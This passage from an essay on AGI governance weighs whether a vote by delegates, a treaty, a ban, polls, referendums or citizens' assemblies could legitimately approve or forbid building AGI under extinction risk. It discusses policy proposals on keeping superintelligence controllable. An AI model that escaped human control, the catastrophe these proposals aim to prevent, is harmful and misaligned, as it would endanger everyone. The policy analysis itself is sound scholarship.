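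Bostrom leaves out the question of which countries would gain most, but notes that citizens of the country leading AGI development might do better than others, and that the people who launch it might gain disproportionate profits and glory. Growiec and Prettner argue that many people could lose even if AGI did what its designers intended, because designers would have to choose one version of human welfare. A system that maximised humanity's total consumption would have no reason to take into account how people divided it, while one designed for equality would redistribute until everyone had the same. Delegates voting to build AGI would be choosing one of these outcomes, perhaps without knowing which.

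Vaccines and phones reached poor countries without any guarantee, but AGI's benefits might not. Companies had a reason to sell phones to poor people, and workers everywhere could bargain with their labour. If AGI did nearly all the work, people who owned none of it would have much less to bargain with. The calculation depends on the benefits being shared, so a delegate who relies on it should ask for binding terms on sharing before voting yes.

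### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Even a unanimous vote would not necessarily show that the gamble is good for everyone by their own standards, because people can vote the same way for reasons that cannot all be right. Mongin (2015) called this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and businesses to end the old way of life. The other group wants it because it expects only a little extra trade, which will leave that way of life intact. An international organisation is ready to build the bridge as soon as the people agree. Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build, because the two groups expect opposite results and each would hate what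 the other hopes for.

A vote on AGI could go wrong in a similar way. Bloc A will accept a risk of up to 5% and believes the risk is 1%. Bloc B will accept up to 35% and believes it is 30%. Both vote yes. If the blocs gave equal weight to each other's estimates, they would settle on 15.5%, and bloc A would vote no. If they instead multiplied their odds together and took the square root, they would get about 6%, which is still above bloc A's limit.

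Economists disagree about how much this should worry us. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so each must think his chance of winning is better than five in six. At least one of them must be wrong, whereas people can have different tastes without anyone being mistaken. The paper argues that the two men's agreement therefore gives society no reason to prefer the duel, though society might have other reasons to allow it.

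The two blocs' agreement passes a later test that the gentlemen's agreement to fight fails. Under this test, proposed in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), a unanimous choice passes if there is some belief that everyone could share and that would justify the choice for each of them. No shared belief would make both gentlemen want to fight, but both blocs would vote yes if they agreed that the risk was 5% or less. A defender of the vote could add that bloc A might be right that the risk is 1%. But if the blocs have equally good evidence, it is hard to justify acting on the more convenient estimate without first comparing the two estimates.

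Other votes for AGI could be more like the duel. Two rival governments might both vote yes because each expects to control the first AGI, though each would prefer no AGI to one controlled by its rival. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, illustrates spurious unanimity with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. If rivals supported AGI for this reason, their unanimity would be a sign of overconfidence.

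Sharing evidence before the vote would help, because people can agree about the risk and all be wrong if they haven't pooled what they know. Mongin shows this with an example about drawing balls from an urn, and something similar could happen with AGI. Suppose a system has two safeguards, either of which would be enough to keep it under control. Each of two blocs has secretly tested a different safeguard and found that it fails. Each assumes that the other safeguard probably works, so both conclude that the system is safe. Anyone who saw both results would know that it isn't safe.

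People can also agree on the voting rule for incompatible reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all accept a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Governments might likewise accept a UN vote on AGI because each side expects to win. The losers could then say that they never expected to be bound by such a result. That would be a weak excuse, since people who accept a fair rule usually accept the chance of losing, but their agreement to the rule would still be little evidence of whether they accept the risk of catastrophe.

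None of this removes whatever legitimacy a vote has. Mongin distinguishes the claim that a unanimous preference shows what is good for society from the claim that the people have a right to decide. Voters often elect a president for conflicting reasons, which he considers a problem for democracy, though not one serious enough to call it into question. But the combined argument needs both claims. The reasons behind the votes matter if a delegate says the vote proves the gamble has the highest expected welfare.

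When people disagree about both probabilities and values, Harsanyi's theorem no longer holds. Mongin explains that a planner then cannot follow standard decision theory and respect every unanimous preference, except in some cases by adopting one person's probabilities or one person's values. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that the difficulty remains even when the planner can treat beliefs more flexibly. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid it by requiring the planner to respect unanimity only when people agree about the probabilities, which allows the planner to combine everyone's beliefs as well as everyone's values. Because forecasts of extinction from AI differ so widely today, this planner would often have to overrule people who all preferred the same option.

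### The comparison with ordinary policy

Governments routinely impose risks on people after doing calculations like these. When they set a speed limit or a standard for drinking water, they knowingly choose not to save some lives that a stricter rule would save. Executive orders from Reagan's presidency to Biden's required American agencies to do a cost-benefit analysis of policies with impacts above $100 million (Cayford, 2023, *The Costly Betrayal of Cost-Benefit's Promise*). Both parties have supported the practice. A supporter of AGI may ask why a favourable calculation should be enough for drinking water but not for AGI.

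One answer is that in ordinary policy a favourable calculation does not give permission either. In January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a rule that would have required large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid or tested weekly. The workplace safety agency estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The Court held that Congress had not given the agency the power to make the rule, and that it was not the judges' role to weigh the lives saved against the costs. The dissenting judges thought Congress had given it that power, but neither side thought the estimate alone was enough.

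The method also works best for small risks, because economists infer the $10 million value of a life from choices about small risks of death. At that rate, people would accept a one-in-three risk of death for $3.3 million, but few would take that sum for a one-in-three chance of dying tonight. Multiplying the usual figure by the AGI risk would therefore underestimate the compensation people would need.

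Ordinary losses also tend to even out across decisions, since someone harmed by a new airport nearby may benefit from a new hospital. Like the defence of fallible courts, this defence of imperfect calculations does not cover a decision that could prevent any later ones.

Defenders of such calculations can accept all this and still say that delegates should have one. Delegates have to decide somehow, and without figures they may be swayed by whichever danger or promise is easiest to imagine. A calculation includes the people who die while the world waits, whom delegates could otherwise forget because nobody would blame them for those deaths. It also forces anyone who favours building to state their assumptions about how cautious people are, who will share the gains and how much safer AGI would be after a delay, so that other delegates can challenge them.

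Economists are also trying to improve the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions that give more weight to some people's gains than to others', and reports that the United States revised its official guidelines in 2023 to bring them closer to this work. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered the withdrawal of one of the main revisions. The choice of weights is a political question that the delegates would have to debate.

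These defenders are right that a vote informed by a calculation is better than a vote without one. Minken (2019), in a chapter on transport policy, suggests why a vote is needed as well. When travellers differ too much for one typical traveller to represent them, adding up their gains requires strong ethical assumptions, and analysts cannot legitimately apply the Kaldor-Hicks test. One alternative Minken mentions is to return to the theory of voting. If this is true for disagreements about transport, it is surely true for disagreements about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

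An unfavourable calculation can still rule out building AGI. If building has lower expected welfare than waiting, even under assumptions that favour building, someone who judges only by totals must vote no, and people who object to the gamble on other grounds will agree. A favourable calculation does not settle the matter, because those other objections remain. Bostrom has suggested that a calculation confined to existing people might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where different ethical views each have some seats. The interests of people who would die during a delay would then be represented in the decision, but the other caucuses could outvote that one.

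## Voting to build, to wait or to forbid

The people who would die during a delay could also lose the vote, and the delegates would then forbid AGI. A ban, like an approval, imposes one group's choice on everyone else. If a ban needed as strong a justification as a vote to build, the UN might have the right to do neither, and companies would go on deciding whether to build AGI.

### Permission and prohibition

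A body could have enough authority to forbid AGI but too little to approve it, just as a police officer may stop a drunk driver but can't give one permission to carry on. People already have a right not to be exposed by developers to a one-in-three risk of catastrophe. Others may protect that right, as a bystander may stop someone playing Russian roulette on a sleeping victim. A ban enforces the right, while those who vote to build are trying to cancel it for billions of people who have not given it up.

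This argument weakens as the risk falls. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, developers would wrong nobody by building, and a ban would stop useful work for no good reason. Delegates would then have to justify the ban as they would any other limit on research. Forecasts of the real risk run from zero to well above one in three, so people who disagree about whether a ban needs a special justification may do so because they accept different forecasts.

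The order of the votes matters too. International law does not specifically forbid building AGI, so if a vote to build failed, companies could continue anyway. Requiring a two-thirds majority would protect people only if states had already banned AGI and needed that majority to lift the ban.

But if a simple majority can impose a ban and only two-thirds can lift it, a ban passed with 51% of the votes could remain in force even after 60% want to build. An expiry date would solve this, but if the delegates were deadlocked when the ban expired, building AGI would become legal again without anyone having approved it. One compromise is to extend the ban by a year after each deadlock and then vote again.

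### What a ban would take

A ban on AGI would also have to be enforced against people who never agreed to it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed how this might work in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

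The treaty also restricts research. Better methods have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for ten years, developers would need only about 1/59,000 of the original amount, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think it is better to restrict the work of the people who could make such advances, who probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

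Countries that stayed out of a ban would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. If they kept working towards superintelligence, members could act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Most of these measures impose much less on people than a one-in-three chance of death. But sabotaging a nuclear-armed state's data centre could start a war, so delegates who voted for a ban would need to decide beforehand how far they would go to enforce it.

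Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close. But if progress were about to stall anyway, the treaty would give governments new surveillance powers and prevent very little.

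A ban could also lead to deaths. The drafters say it might last for decades, and at today's rate about 1.8 billion people would die in 30 years, some of whom AGI might have saved. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI and would allow exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology. These provisions would reduce the loss of life, but nobody knows by how much.

Finally, a ban could become permanent. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and both would have to agree to any change of policy, so either could keep the ban in place for ever. If training methods kept improving, either could also make the ban useless by refusing to lower the treaty's limits. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

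### What the proposals require

The drafters' conditions for ending the halt include years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The drafters consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

An earlier and much shorter proposal came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. Its October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement, and the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. Because the statement requires both conditions, no majority, however large, could approve a one-in-three risk.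 But it does not say who would judge whether scientists agree, and a few stubborn dissenters could keep the question open for decades.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, would allow much more. Its *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan in July. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check. Other countries with major AI programmes or a part in making chips would join later.

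Under Plan A, developers pause in the mid-2030s once they have AI that outperforms top human experts, which already counts as AGI here. They may continue only when they have solved alignment, and the pause can last indefinitely. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow the plan. According to the summary, this is like playing Russian roulette with everyone, but every alternative is worse. This argument applies the "others will build it anyway" defence to governments, and it depends on the claim that a longer halt is unachievable.

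Kokotajlo also explains why ending a ban could be dangerous. If a deal collapsed after several years, developers might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as before, and the race would go faster than if nobody had ever paused. Under Plan A, governments would therefore destroy the data centres built since the deal if it broke down. Because they would no longer trust each other by then, the means of destroying the data centres would need to be in place from the start.

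In 2025 a panel of experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, reported to a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. According to *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), the panel proposed an observatory to give early warnings, a certification system, a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI, and a framework convention with stricter rules for riskier systems. The rules could include licences, joint research facilities and limits that developers must not cross. The panel warned that the effects of AGI may be irreversible, but also listed the loss of its benefits among the dangers of failing to act.

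Bostrom's "open global investment" model would leave development to companies, under government safety rules, and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. This would spread the profits and some of the control more widely. But shareholders usually vote in proportion to what they own, so people without savings would have no say. Owning a share in a company also does not mean agreeing to its risks.

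The newest proposal came on 30 November 2026, when Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. It would build on a September declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre (2026), the president of the Future of Life Institute, went further in *Statement*, his response to that week's UN meetings. He asked every country to require companies to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it.

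| Proposal | Who decides | Rule for going ahead | Acceptable risk | Can the decision be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | No figure | The ban can be lifted |
| Draft treaty | United States and China at first | Both must agree | 10% is too high | Limits can change if both agree |
| Plan A | National governments, starting with the United States and China | Continue only when alignment is solved | No limit; about 15% expected | Yes, until superintelligence |
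| Expert report | States, through a convention | Stricter rules for riskier systems | No figure | Perhaps not, once AGI exists |
| Open global investment | Companies and their shareholders, under government rules | Company decisions within safety rules | No figure | No special provision |
| Manchester Compact | Governments that join | Not yet set | No figure | Aims to keep humans in control |

None of these proposals would let a majority of states approve AGI at a known risk of catastrophe. The draft treaty comes closest to a formal decision to build, but it leaves that decision to two governments. They may be entitled to stop their own companies, and other countries would have little reason to object, since they would be safer. But lifting the ban would put every other country at risk, and countries such as Malawi would have no vote on it. The Council could invite other countries to join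 its discussions, but would not have to.

Many experts would object to leaving the decision to so few. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society about thresholds that would trigger extra safety measures or a pause. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set these thresholds alone, and warned that companies might underestimate a risk to stay below a threshold. Four in ten of those invited took part, and the survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea.

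Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He also regretted that his scenario includes little serious regulation before the deal with China, because he now thinks American rules should come first and would make a deal more likely.

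### What people say they want

A survey of 933 Australians gives the most direct evidence on how much risk people would accept (Noetel 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Catastrophe here is broader than extinction and includes, for example, biological attacks made possible by AI.

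Someone with 40 years left who simply counted expected years could accept a one-in-three risk, far more than the people who refused 1% would accept. Perhaps those people doubted the benefits would arrive, or cared about things the count leaves out. Some may have treated 1% as just "some risk" without weighing the number. But the other half did not refuse, so a vote at 1% could go either way.

Noetel also reports that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would accept even a 50-year delay. Someone who counted only the years of life of people now alive might disagree. About 7% of them would die during a ten-year delay, more than the 4.5 percentage points of risk it would remove, so launching at once would save more of them if AI could end most deaths as soon as it arrived.

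Americans have answered more questions about whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), includes the descriptions that respondents read first. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to AGI. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The pollsters told respondents that supporters expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks".

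The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of those surveyed said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, including 30% who chose "never". For expert-level AI, 17% chose "never" and another 40% wanted proof of safety first. Only 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

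Among respondents, 58% thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. The Institute campaigns on this issue. Respondents also read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within weeks, which may have alarmed some of them. It is also easy to ask for proof of safety when nobody says how long that would take.

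Two polls from September 2026 show how much the wording matters. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% were in favour and 25% against, with 63% support even among Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults in a CBS News and YouGov poll wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

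These results are compatible, because people can want better AI and still oppose superintelligence. But either side could quote the poll that suits it. Someone who thinks the US must beat China might accept a ban only if China did too, and a question about an American bill does not test that.

In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* described another October poll, in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. That figure is the share of people who think the risk is high, not their estimate of its probability.

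### What a poll can show about consent

A good poll can test claims about what people want, such as Decker's claim that everyone alive would accept some risk for immortality. If half of a representative sample refuses a risk, it is false that everyone has accepted it. The Australian results do not refute Decker's claim, since Noetel's respondents were offered only 20 more years, but they make it hard to assume that people would readily take the risk.

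A poll in favour of building would show much less about consent. Nobody would have asked the people outside the sample, and even those who said yes would only have answered a hypothetical question, like a patient who tells a pollster that they would accept a risky operation but has not agreed to have one.

These polls also come from two rich countries, so they cannot test Jones's prediction that poor people should accept more risk than rich people. A government that wanted to know what the farmer thinks could pay for a survey in Malawi at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading AI model.

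### A vote by everyone

A global referendum would at least let people answer for themselves. Voters might be told that scientists know how to build superintelligence and will do so only if a majority votes yes. There would be a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance of utopia, in which every disease is cured, people live as long as they like, and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today.

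The risk on this ballot is less than a third of the one the UN delegates faced, and it is not far-fetched. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Economic models give no single answer on whether to accept such a risk. In Jones's model, a voter with a gamma of 2 should refuse a 10% risk for unlimited wealth alone, but accept it if AI also doubled lifespans.

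A worldwide popular vote would not let small countries outvote large ones, but it would still leave out children. If 60% of the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults voted, a simple majority would be about 1.7 billion people, or about a fifth of humanity. Even if 70% voted and all of them said yes, they would make up just under half of humanity.

Organisers could require majorities in most regions as well as a majority of all voters, just as Switzerland changes its constitution only when a majority of voters and a majority of cantons agree. Parents could vote on behalf of their children. The referendum would then have more legitimacy than a vote by delegates, though the people who voted no would still not have consented.

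A global vote would also be hard to hold. India's 2024 election took about six weeks, with more than 600 million people voting. A global vote would need several times as many voters, including people in one-party states whose governments might not allow a free campaign or count the votes honestly. If organisers left those countries out, their people would face the risk without a vote.

The wording would be even harder to get right. The ballot treats 10% as a known figure, and it promises that everyone will be rich without saying who would control the superintelligence or make its owners share. It also leaves out the option of waiting. Most of the Australians who were offered a safer launch ten years later chose it, so a third box, "wait until the risk is below 1%", might well beat both of the others, and the choice of which boxes to print could decide the result.

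### Assemblies chosen by lottery

A citizens' assembly could look into such questions before anyone votes. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the population, then give them time to hear experts and debate with each other. In 2021 the Global Assembly did this on climate change, with about 100 members from around the world meeting online. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen at random recommended liberalising the abortion law in 2017, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban in a referendum the following year.

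An assembly on AGI could question company heads, compare forecasts and ask why the ballot has no option to wait. Few of its members would expect large profits from building, so they would be better judges than delegates from countries with leading AI companies. Rulers could not choose the members, though some governments might refuse to let people take part or punish them for their answers.

An assembly of 100 people chosen at random from the whole world would have only about a one-in-four chance of including anyone from Malawi, while an assembly of 1,000 would include about three Malawians on average. The members would all hear the same experts, so whoever selected those experts would have great influence over the assembly.

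Even a well-run assembly, like delegates, could not consent on other people's behalf, but it would not need their consent to refuse to build. An assembly could therefore have the power to block a launch but not to approve one. It could also write the ballot for a referendum, including the option to wait, and decide what safety evidence voters should see before they vote.
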